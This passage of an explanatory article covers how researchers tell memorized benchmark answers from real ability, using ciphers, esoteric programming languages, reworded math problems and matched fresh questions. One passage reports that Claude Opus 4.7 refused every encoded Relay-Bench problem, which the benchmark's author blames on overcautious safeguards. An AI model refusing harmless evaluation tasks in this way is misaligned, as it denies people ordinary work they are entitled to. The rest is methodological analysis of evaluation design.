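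The enciphering results, which GPT-4o produced without written working, are better evidence of memorization. It enciphered 16 of 25 English texts correctly at a shift of 3, the most common of the shifts tested, and none at shifts of 6 or 9. With nonsense words at a shift of 3, it got one of 25 right. Memorizing what common words look like at a shift of 3 would explain these results well. A tendency to write likely English can't explain them, because the correct output is gibberish in every case.

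Nonsense words prevent lucky guesses, but they can also mislead a model that is using the right method. QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, often treated its decoded text as a possible mistake because it wasn't English, and it reached its token limit without giving an answer.

### When decoding is part of the difficulty

*Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) encodes questions to make them harder and keeps them private to prevent contamination. Each of the 30 problems chains together two to 13 smaller tasks, such as web searches, integrals and sudoku puzzles, and has a single final answer. For some problems, a program adds 7,813 characters of irrelevant notes about a fictional user, then replaces every word, number and symbol of the problem with a three-letter code. The prompt includes the dictionary, in which some codes differ only in capitalization. The longest problems need over 10,000 lookups.

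Models may use any tools they have, including running code, and a few lines of code can decode the whole prompt. A model that does this needs very little skill at reading an unfamiliar format. It must choose to write the program, copy a long dictionary into it without mistakes, and have enough room left to solve the problem.

GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 43.3%, and the three models tested averaged 33.3%, or 30 correct answers in 90 attempts. Only 50 attempts ended in an answer that the scoring program could read, so 40 of the 60 failures had no readable answer. Claude Opus 4.7 got all but one of its readable answers right, but four of the seven longest problems were encoded, and it refused all four. Swayne blames overcautious safeguards. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have decoded the problem.

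Scores would be low even without the encoding, because one mistake anywhere in the chain makes the final answer wrong. A model that gets each of 13 tasks right 95% of the time would solve the whole chain only 51% of the time.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved one of the seven longest problems. Swayne reports no results for the same problems in plain text, so it's impossible to tell whether the code, the irrelevant notes, the length or the questions themselves caused the failures. The overall score is a reasonable but imprecise measure of how reliably a model finishes long, awkward jobs with tools.

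## Unfamiliar programming languages, with and without tools

Asking for a familiar program in a language that hardly anyone uses is a more drastic change than renaming the program's variables. A memorized Python solution won't run in that language, but a model that has learned how the solution works can still reuse the method.

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested models this way with esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes, puzzles or experiments. They wrote 80 short problems, from printing "Hello World" to multiplying matrices, and asked models to solve each one in five languages. Brainfuck has only eight single-character commands, which act on a row of memory cells. Befunge-98 programs are grids that the computer can read in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any effect. Unlambda has functions but no variables, and Shakespeare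 programs look like plays, with the calculations written as dialogue.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python. GPT-5.4 had the best score in the esoteric languages, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. In these languages, no model solved any problem outside the easiest quarter.

Three months later, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems in four of the languages when it could use tools.

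### One task in two languages

A Python program that repeats a line of input is

`print(input())`

and a Brainfuck program for the same task is

`,[.,]`

The first comma reads a character and stores its numeric code in a memory cell. The brackets mark a loop that repeats until the cell contains zero. Inside the loop, the full stop prints the character and the comma reads the next one. When the input runs out, the comma stores a zero and the loop ends.

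In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) explained Brainfuck to six models, gave them examples, and asked them to write programs in it. When the task was to copy a five-character string, o1 succeeded 95% of the time, GPT-4o never did, and the best of the other four succeeded 9% of the time. When the task was to sort five items, o1 succeeded 1% of the time and the other models never did.

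Adding two numbers is much harder in Brainfuck than copying text. The program reads the digit 5 as its character code, 53, and to print 12 it has to output the codes for "1" and "2". A memory cell holds only numbers from 0 to 255, so one of the test cases, 999 + 1, needs several cells for each number and a way to carry between them. Other cases include negative numbers. Claude Opus 4.6's first working program for this problem was 24,500 characters long.

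Prefix notation doesn't change the arithmetic, but in Brainfuck a programmer has to build decimal addition from instructions as basic as adding one to a memory cell. Switching to Brainfuck therefore makes the problem harder as well as less familiar, so failure is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know how to add.

### The case that rarity explains the gap

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to how little the models have seen of these languages. They also argue that developers have no commercial reason to change this, since nobody needs software in Brainfuck. The prompts included documentation for each language, and one author solved most of the problems using only that documentation and an interpreter, a program that runs the code. The documentation was therefore enough for a person who could test each attempt, but the models had much less opportunity to test theirs.

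GPT-5.4's mistakes give the explanation some support. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, 15% to 20% of its failed programs broke the language's rules, while 35% to 60% ran normally but gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of the failed programs never ran. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the model had learned the grammar of the two better-known languages but not of the rest. The *EsoLang-Bench* website gives a different breakdown, in which most errors in both Befunge-98 and Shakespeare occurred while the program was running. The two breakdowns may cover different sets of attempts, but the discrepancy makes a clear division between the languages less certain.

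The inventors of these languages made them hard on purpose, which could explain the low scores. Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone shouldn't lead to single-digit scores, since AI systems have reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and made new mathematical discoveries. They add that models do well in Rust, which is less common than Python, and that on another test accuracy fell only gradually as problems got deeper.

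The Olympiad results show that models can solve some very hard problems, but not that they can write thousands of Brainfuck commands without a mistake. Rust is more common than Brainfuck, but it is also easier to use because it has variables and functions. As in the addition tests, a small, steady error rate can also make scores collapse. If a model gets each command right 99.9% of the time, it will write a 1,000-command program without a mistake 37% of the time, but a 5,000-command program less than 1% of the time. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that settling the question would take a controlled experiment, such as comparing models that had practiced an invented language of matched complexity with models that hadn't.

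Results from languages closer to Python suggest that design matters a good deal. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four languages, including Minipy, a shortened form of Python, and Pyth, a very terse relative that puts operators before their operands. When a model's own hand-checked solutions were added to the prompt as examples, accuracy rose from 51% to 65% on HumanEval problems in Minipy and from 16.67% to 30.82% on a different set in Pyth. Both starting scores are above the best in EsoLang-Bench, although the problems and models differ. The gains are also larger than in EsoLang-Bench, where three worked examples added 0.8 points on average. Examples may help more when the new language resembles one the model already knows, or when they resemble the problem at hand.

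### Repository counts as a measure of rarity

Sharma and Chopra measured each language's rarity by counting the GitHub repositories (online project folders) that carried its topic tag in May 2026. By this count, Python had between 340 and over 60,000 times as many repositories as each of the five languages.

| Language | Tagged repositories | Best score without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
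| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

These counts don't predict the scores well. Models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many repositories, and Shakespeare has the fewest repositories but wasn't the hardest language. The counts are also imprecise because tags are optional and don't always mark programs written in the language. Many Brainfuck repositories probably contain an interpreter written in an ordinary language and few Brainfuck programs, and the "whitespace" tag may include tools for tidying the spacing of ordinary code.

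Sharma and colleagues counted differently, searching a public collection of code by file type. They found roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, and one Shakespeare file for every 10 million. Brainfuck is therefore 340 or 100,000 times rarer than Python, depending on what one counts. Both methods show that these languages are rare, but like the other measures of rarity, they describe public data and not a commercial model's training data.

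The commercial argument also weakened once the benchmark was public, because a prominent leaderboard gives developers a reason to train their models for the benchmark. Sharma and Chopra planned to add unpublished problems every six months, starting in November 2026.

### What the models were allowed to do

In the original tests, the model had to return only a program, without comments or explanation. Each response could have at most 32,000 tokens. In the most successful method, the researchers ran the program, sent back the results, and let the model revise it up to five times.

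These conditions didn't stop the models from solving the problems in Python, where the programs are short. They matter more in Brainfuck, where a program can run to tens of thousands of characters. If the limit also covered a model's private reasoning, as such limits usually do, planning the memory cells at length would have left less room for the program. The model also had to write every character itself and couldn't run part of the program to test it.

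The feedback showed the input, expected output and actual output for all six test cases. The agents in the later study saw only results for the hidden tests, without the inputs or expected outputs, but they could test their programs on their own inputs as often as they liked.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | One program per response | Files it can edit and reuse |
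| Test runs | After each response, by the researchers | Unlimited, by the agent |
| Scored attempts | One, plus up to five revisions | Three |
| Token limit | 32,000 per response | 32,000 per turn, over many turns |
| Earlier problems | Not available | Work from the same session stays available |

Some of the low scores may have causes other than weak programming. In the tests with worked examples, the prompt included solutions to three of the benchmark's own problems. Copying them would have scored 3.8%, yet GPT-5.4 scored 2.5% in Brainfuck, and every model scored zero in Whitespace. Unless the researchers excluded those problems from the scoring, the models failed to reproduce programs given in the prompt. In Whitespace, they often added visible text such as an English introduction. The paper describes the language as ignoring visible characters but reports that the interpreter rejected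 programs containing them. An interpreter that ignored them might not have helped much, because it would have read the spaces between English words as commands.

The Shakespeare instructions may also have been a problem. The sample program in *EsoLang-Bench* sets a value with the line "You are 72", which the later study's reference card lists as invalid.

It is also unclear which model produced the headline score. The March version of the paper reported results for GPT-5.2 and the May revision for GPT-5.4, but the Brainfuck and Befunge-98 scores are identical in both versions under all four prompting methods that can be compared, which would rarely happen with two different models.

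### The same problems with tools

In the follow-up study, each agent worked through all 80 problems in a language in one session. It could edit files, run shell commands and test programs locally before submitting. A problem counted as solved only if a single submission passed all six hidden tests. The study did not include Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
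|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

Whitespace went from completely unsolved to the easiest of the four languages. Brainfuck, which has by far the most repositories, was the hardest on average. Rarity does not easily explain these results, but they make sense if the main obstacle is writing long programs without mistakes.

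The scores are unlikely to come from memorizing the benchmark, because OpenAI and Anthropic released the two strongest models shortly before it appeared. The models may still have seen Brainfuck programs for common tasks such as sorting. Repeating each session twice changed the number of solved problems by at most two, so luck doesn't explain the differences between agents.

Tools alone don't account for the improvement. The first version of *EsoLang-Bench* included two agents that could run an interpreter. The one based on GPT-5.2 solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems, and the one based on Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 12.5%. The later agents used newer models and had different instructions, which included testing thoroughly and using all three submissions.

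The six agents' published scores on SWE-bench Verified were much closer together, ranging from 73.0% to 79.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 mini on that benchmark, but only about a third as high as GPT-5.4 mini in the esoteric languages. Contamination of SWE-bench could produce that pattern, but so could extra practice with Python or weaker use of the tools.

### Writing programs that write programs

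The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. They wrote Python programs that produced it, a technique called metaprogramming. A very simple case is

`print("+" * 65 + ".")`

which prints 65 plus signs and a full stop. Run as Brainfuck, those 66 characters raise a memory cell to 65 and print the letter with that code, A.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck solutions by hand. On the fourth problem, adding two integers, its handwritten program failed. Without anyone suggesting it, Opus then wrote a Python library that tracked the memory cells and could generate the commands for copying a value, comparing two values or adding decimal digits. It used the library to produce a 24,500-character program that passed, and reused the library on later problems.

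Sharma and colleagues then barred the two strongest agents from using such generators. Their scores fell sharply in both Befunge-98 and Brainfuck. The table shows the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80.

| Conditions | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, up to five revisions | 5 | – |
| Agent, no generators | 29 | 27 |
| Agent, generators in Rust | 79 | 55 |
| Agent, generators in JavaScript | 77 | 63 |
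| Agent, generators in Python | 79 | 64 |

The results in JavaScript and Rust show that the agents needed a language they already knew well, but it didn't have to be Python. The ban also took away the agents' shell, which they had used to run all kinds of commands, so losing the generators may not explain the whole drop. Even so, both agents solved over a third of the problems by writing Brainfuck directly, far more than any model had solved without tools.

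The researchers did not report the same ban for Whitespace, where Opus had built a generator before attempting the first problem. We therefore don't know how many of Opus's 80 Whitespace solutions depended on a generator.

### Helping the weaker agents

The weaker agents might have failed because they never thought of writing a generator, or because they couldn't build a working one. To find out which, the researchers gave three of them written advice based on Opus's approach. In a separate condition, they added some of the stronger agents' helper code, but no solutions to the problems.

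| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made little difference, but the code let Sonnet solve 52 more Brainfuck problems. Sonnet evidently understood those problems well enough to solve them, and its original score of 15% mostly reflected the difficulty of building the basic parts. Haiku's scores hardly changed, and we can't tell whether it failed to understand the problems in this form or couldn't use the code. Allowing more interpreter runs helped Opus but not Haiku.

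### Does writing Python evade the test?

If the test is meant to measure whether a model can work in an unfamiliar language, there is a good case that using a generator evades it. The agent does most of the work in a language it has practiced heavily, much as a model might rewrite prefix notation as infix before doing the arithmetic. On this view, GPT-5.4's score of 29 out of 80 for direct writing better measures its skill in Brainfuck, and its score of 79 mostly reflects its skill in Python.

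But writing a generator requires more knowledge of the new language than rewriting an expression does. The Python program runs before the test numbers are available, so it can't calculate the answer itself. It has to produce Brainfuck code that reads any two numbers, adds them and prints the sum. The agent must therefore understand how Brainfuck's loops and memory behave, because a remembered Python solution supplies only the general method. Human programmers do something similar when they write compilers, which translate programs into instructions that are tedious to write by hand. Sharma and colleagues consider this ability to make an unfamiliar system usable the important one, since companies often have internal languages and tools that are absent from public code.

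The second view is more persuasive for an evaluator worried about contamination. An agent can't pass by reciting a Python answer, even if it writes a lot of Python along the way. It may have remembered how to build a generator, because hobbyists have published tools that produce Brainfuck, but that is a general technique, not an answer to a test question. However, results obtained with generators don't show whether a model can read and write a strange notation unaided.

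The original score of 11.2% is hard to use for either purpose because a model could fail due to the length of the program, a lack of testing or the form of its output. The *EsoLang-Bench* website nonetheless presents the low scores as evidence that models rely on memorized training data instead of "genuine programming reasoning".

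## Experiments that separate recall from trouble with the format

When a model scores lower on leaked questions after their format changes, the drop has several possible explanations. To isolate the effect of the format, an evaluator can add questions the model can't have seen and ask those in both formats too. The model can't recall answers to these questions, so any points it loses on them when the format changes come from the format.

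### Four scores instead of two

The model from the earlier example recalls the answers to 30% of the leaked questions and solves 60% of the rest (*r* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.6). As before, *d* is the chance that it handles the new format.

| Questions | Usual format | New format, if it blocks recall and the model reads it perfectly | New format, if recall survives and *d* = 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
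| Fresh | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

As before, the leaked score in the new format is the same under both explanations, but the fresh score differs.

The evaluator can also work backward from the scores. Write *L* and *F* for the scores on leaked and fresh questions in the usual format, *L′* and *F′* for the scores in the new one, and *r′* for the recall that survives the change. Then

*d* = *F′* / *F*

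*r* = (*L* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

*r′* = (*L′*/*d* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

In the last column of the table, *d* is 0.50/0.60, or 5/6. Dividing the leaked score of 0.60 by 5/6 gives 0.72, so *r′* is 0.12/0.40, or 0.3, and all the recall has survived. Misreading has lowered both scores by a sixth, so the gap between leaked and fresh questions has also shrunk by a sixth, from 12 points to 10. Subtracting the scores would be slightly misleading because the smaller gap looks like some loss of recall.

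The calculation assumes that the leaked and fresh questions are equally hard, and that the format lowers the model's score equally on both sets. If the fresh questions were 12 points harder, a model with no recall would appear to have an *r* of 0.3.

The evaluator also has to know which questions leaked into the training data. If half of the supposedly fresh questions had leaked too, *F* would be 0.66 and *r* would be 0.18. Searching the training text is only a partial solution, because a word-matching search misses reformatted copies. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own check of OLMo 2's data.

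Finally, the model's score on fresh questions must leave room for improvement. A model that solves 98% of them would score only 98.6% on leaked questions, even if it recalled 30% of the answers.

The design also needs many questions. With 100 of each kind, the 12-point gap in the usual format has a standard error of almost 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 of each, the standard error is about 3 points.

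### Experiments with known leaks

Brown and colleagues (2020) couldn't tell whether a change of layout had kept GPT-3 from using the Winograd schemas in its training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to the one needed to find out. The researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch. They removed documents that matched the test questions from the training text, then inserted each question 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. They therefore knew which questions had leaked, and random assignment made the leaked and fresh questions equally hard on average.

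One of the tests was WinoGrande, a larger collection modeled on the Winograd schemas. The researchers put some questions into the training text as complete sentences with the blank filled in correctly, and others as multiple-choice questions. When they tested the models on these questions in the other format, recall didn't carry over, and the models did worse on leaked questions than on unseen ones. For questions inserted as multiple choice and tested as sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies in the training text rose.

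The formula above assumes that memory either helps or has no effect, so it would return a negative *r′* for this result, where memory hurt. WinoGrande questions come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers, and the models also did worse on the twins of leaked questions, because the remembered answer is wrong for the twin. It is less clear why changing only the layout should hurt. These models are small by current standards, but the result suggests that leaked questions in a new format can understate a model's ability even when the model reads the format well.

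Researchers can also compare models instead of questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalyzed published results for 74 copies of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained on a benchmark in known ways. Each copy had answered the original questions and paraphrases of them, as had the clean Llama 2 models. Because every model answered the same questions, differences in difficulty cancel out.

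On HellaSwag, the clean models, which had not been trained on the test, scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals. The rewording had made the questions harder for all the models. An evaluator who had only a suspect model's two scores would have attributed those 21 points to memorization.

After subtracting the clean model's gap, Xiao and Cheng found an average effect of 18.7 points in copies trained on the test itself and −1.2 points in copies trained only on the benchmark's legitimate practice questions. There were only two copies of the second kind, so this is weak evidence that practice doesn't produce the same effect as recall.

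The method failed on copies of the model trained on the paraphrases. These copies did better on the paraphrases than on the originals, giving a corrected effect of −9.1 points, which looks like the opposite of contamination. A 33.4-point gap between the paraphrases and newly written questions revealed the leak. An evaluator could run into the same problem if the prefix version of a test has leaked, and fresh questions protect against this.

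*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of MMLU questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 points overall and 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper presents this as direct evidence that part of the score reflects familiar wording. That may be right, but a model that had never seen the questions might also have lost 7 points.

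### Controls that narrow down the cause

If the fresh questions show that the format does cost something, further controls can help to find out why.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the question back before solving it | Misreading | Recall, which the translation may restore |
| Solved examples in the new format | Confusion about the notation or the expected answer | Whether the examples also taught the kind of problem |
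| Brief training on the format with unrelated problems | Lack of practice with the format | Side effects of the training |
| Several unfamiliar formats | A quirk of one notation | Costs that all the formats share |
| Human baselines | Unclear or harder questions | Difficulties that only models have |

Translating back is the easiest of these experiments to run. The evaluator asks the model to rewrite × + 3 4 − 10 2 in ordinary notation without solving it, and a program checks the result. Suppose the model scores 0.50 on fresh prefix questions. If it translates five in six of them correctly and solves 60% of those, misreading explains the whole loss. If it translates nearly all of them correctly, it can read the notation, and its errors must come later, when it works in the notation or writes the answer.

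Asking for the translation and the solution in one response is a different test, because the model may recall a memorized answer once it has rewritten the question. This makes the test informative on leaked questions. If the unfamiliar format had blocked all recall, translating first could raise the score on leaked questions from 0.60 to 0.72 and leave the score on fresh ones at 0.60. Reasoning models often translate without being asked, so an evaluator who can read the chain of thought should count how often they do.

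Solved examples must use fresh problems, and prompts in the usual format must include the same number of them. Otherwise, an improvement might only reflect arithmetic the model learned from the examples.

For format training, the evaluator can generate unrelated expressions and train the model to convert them between infix and prefix without showing their results, so the model practices the notation but not the arithmetic. If its score on fresh prefix questions then rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the loss came from unfamiliarity. A second copy should get the same amount of training on ordinary infix expressions, to account for side effects of retraining. Format training requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. It also works against the purpose of the unfamiliar format, because a model fluent in prefix may more easily recognize a leaked question that has been rewritten in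 it.

Using several formats gives a rougher check. If three formats all block recall and cause no trouble, the leaked questions should score 0.60 in each. If recall is intact and the model can handle the formats 95%, 83% and 60% of the time, the scores will be about 0.68, 0.60 and 0.43. A wide spread therefore suggests that trouble with the notation is lowering the scores. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the formats block recall, since prefix and postfix might well cause the same amount of trouble.

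People can check whether a rewritten question is still clear and about as hard as before, but this doesn't show that the notation is easy for a model, which processes the text as tokens that people never see.

### Fresh questions in the usual format

Evaluators who only want to know whether a score is inflated can skip the unfamiliar format and compare leaked questions with new ones in plain English. Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known example, GSM1k, in 2024. Its writers produced 2,108 problems in the style of GSM8K. The researchers used independent solvers and an audit to remove faulty problems, then kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

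Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions. (Zhang and colleagues' summary on the website of Scale AI, the company behind the study, gives a figure of up to 13%.) The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 did 6% worse but still solved over half of the new questions, so a drop didn't mean that a model could only recite.

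The researchers tried to make GSM1k as difficult as GSM8K. Given four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k, people picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Only 14 people took part, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign that the new questions were harder. The researchers also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K. They found little difference between scores on the two sets, but these models are so weak at arithmetic that the result is almost no evidence of equal difficulty.

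The small drops among leading models could mean either that their developers had kept GSM8K out of the training data or that the models were good enough to solve the problems without it. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If a model can already solve nearly every problem on a test, leaked answers can barely raise its score, so the test can't show whether they leaked.

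A drop in score does not prove a leak either. Models that assigned GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that this model learned GSM8K's methods, but not its questions, from training on machine-generated solutions. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that imperfect matching between the two sets, or habits tuned to GSM8K's style, could also explain the gap. It proposes checking the matching by testing whether the two sets can be told apart by superficial features alone.

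Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so newer models may have trained on it. School arithmetic is also too easy for current models. A newer comparison, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that models have become too specialized in familiar tasks. But there was no clean model or group of human programmers for comparison, so the changed tasks could be harder, which would explain part of the 13.3- and 15.8-point drops.

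The paper's evidence of leaks is much stronger. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, received a test question with some solved examples and kept writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same test, with their reference answers, none of which were in the prompt. Counting only complete matches, it reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. These two models are therefore good candidates for the two rows of the two-by-two design if an evaluator wants to run it on real models.

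The paper adjusts scores by marking every reproduced question wrong, which lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The adjusted score is far too low as an estimate of ability, because ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of the questions and so could score at most 19.9%. The same figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the questions it didn't reproduce and 92% of those it did. The questions it didn't reproduce may have leaked too, so the 86% could also be inflated. Testing ERNIE on new questions would show how much of its score reflects ability.

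Another weakness of sorting questions by whether a model can reproduce them is that the memorized questions may be easier or harder than the rest. *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (2025) sorted multiple-choice questions this way and concluded that memorization doesn't necessarily improve performance.

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's answers to original questions with its answers to newly generated ones of the same intended difficulty, without letting it write out a chain of thought. This should lower a strong model's score when it has to calculate, making recall easier to detect. It also prevents the model from writing out a translation. But a model still has to generate and check the new questions, and the comparison depends on how closely their difficulty matches that of the originals.

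### When the new questions are harder

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They reported that all 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. They suggested contamination as one explanation, and also argued that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

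The paper's own table shows less uniform results. GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. The largest drops, of up to 65%, come from a separate test that adds irrelevant details, such as that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average. That test measures whether a model can ignore distractions, so a model that had never seen the benchmark could also fail it.

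In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov reanalyzed the published scores. They pointed out that a score on 100 questions is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of the originals right, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 80% to 93%, and that range includes its 82.1% average on the new versions. When each model was analyzed separately, three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. The models as a group showed weak evidence of a decline.

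They also found that the new questions used larger numbers. In the one template printed in the paper, the original question has 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues used a separate addition test to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this question right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from one template and may not hold for the other 99.

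Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated the objection about arithmetic. They extracted the equations from Gemma 2 9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Over a four-step solution, that difference would lower accuracy by only about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 8. They also found that changing only the names had much less effect than changing the numbers. Both explanations predict this result, because a remembered answer is still right when only the names change.

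Mirzadeh and colleagues answered the statistical criticism by arguing that a true reasoner who can solve a question should solve it every time, whatever the names in it, so any variation is a sign of something other than reasoning. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Their standard seems too strict for this purpose, because a model that reasons well but occasionally slips would fail it without having memorized anything.

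Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. After allowing for dependence among the 50 versions of a question, they found a significant difference in eight models. The table compares some of their results with the earlier ones.

| Model | Original questions | GSM-Symbolic | Significant in the reanalysis of published scores? | Significant in the 2026 rerun? |
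|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 50.0% | 25.6% | Yes, worse | No |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | Yes, worse | Yes |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | Yes, worse | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.0% | 74.6% | Yes, better | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | No | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | No | Yes |

The reanalysis uses the scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues published, and two of them look wrong. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B have exactly the same GSM-Symbolic averages and standard deviations as their instruction-tuned versions, although their scores on the original questions differ. If these are copying errors, two of the four significant differences in the reanalysis are not real, including Gemma 7B's 24-point "drop", the largest in the table.

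The rerun confirmed that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger. After Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the difference was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They then tried four other prompts, which work much like the controls above. In one, the model restated the given quantities before solving the problem. In two others, it wrote a short program so that a computer did the arithmetic.

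Gemma 2B's performance drop disappeared when it restated the quantities, which suggests that it had been losing track of them. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote programs, which suggests weak arithmetic. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer to the new plain-English prompts, so the format had become the obstacle. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than learned patterns.

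These diagnoses are tentative because a drop can stop being significant without becoming much smaller, especially with only 100 original questions. For the same reason, the 12 models without a significant difference may still have lost a few points. The eight significant results were also not corrected for testing 20 models, and every model in the study is older and has fewer than 30 billion parameters. The study still shows how one pattern of scores can have several causes.

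Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, used simple addition to isolate the effect of wording. They gave Llama 2 7B 1,000 pairs of numbers in seven differently worded requests. "Find the sum of" was the easiest wording, and "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values" was the hardest.

They then trained the model on 700 of the pairs, each in a single wording, and tested it on every pair in all seven wordings. This extends the two-by-two design from two wordings to seven. For several number lengths, the model did better on new pairs in an easy wording than on leaked pairs in a hard one. An evaluator who reworded a leaked test could therefore hide contamination by making the questions easier, or seem to find it by making them harder.

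The wording of the leaked sums also mattered. Training on the easiest wording helped with more of the other wordings than training on the hardest did. When each leaked sum appeared four times in the same wording, the model averaged 71.0% on wordings it hadn't seen, compared with 61.4% when each sum appeared once in each of four wordings. This suggests that a model's improvement from format training will depend on the exact practice material, so the evaluator should keep and publish that material.

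### What to report about a test in an unfamiliar format

A reader can't interpret a score in a strange notation without knowing how the evaluator produced it. A useful evaluation report would include:

- **The claim.** Is the score meant to measure arithmetic, or arithmetic in prefix notation? The second claim needs far less support.
- **The rewriting.** The exact rule, a full sample prompt, any explanation of the notation, and the number of solved examples. If the format or the rewritten questions were already public, the report should give the date.
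- **The evidence of a leak.** What leaked, into which model, and how the evaluator knows. For fresh questions, who or what wrote them, and when.
- **All four scores.** The number of questions behind each, with confidence intervals, and the results for individual questions if the evaluator can release them. If a score is missing, the report should say which explanations remain open.
- **The evidence of equal difficulty.** Results from a clean model or from people, and a comparison of obvious features such as the size of the numbers and the length of the solution.
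- **The conditions.** Reasoning settings, token limits, tools, and the share of answers that the scoring program couldn't read.
- **Translation.** How accurately the model converts the new format into the usual one, and whether it did so during the test.

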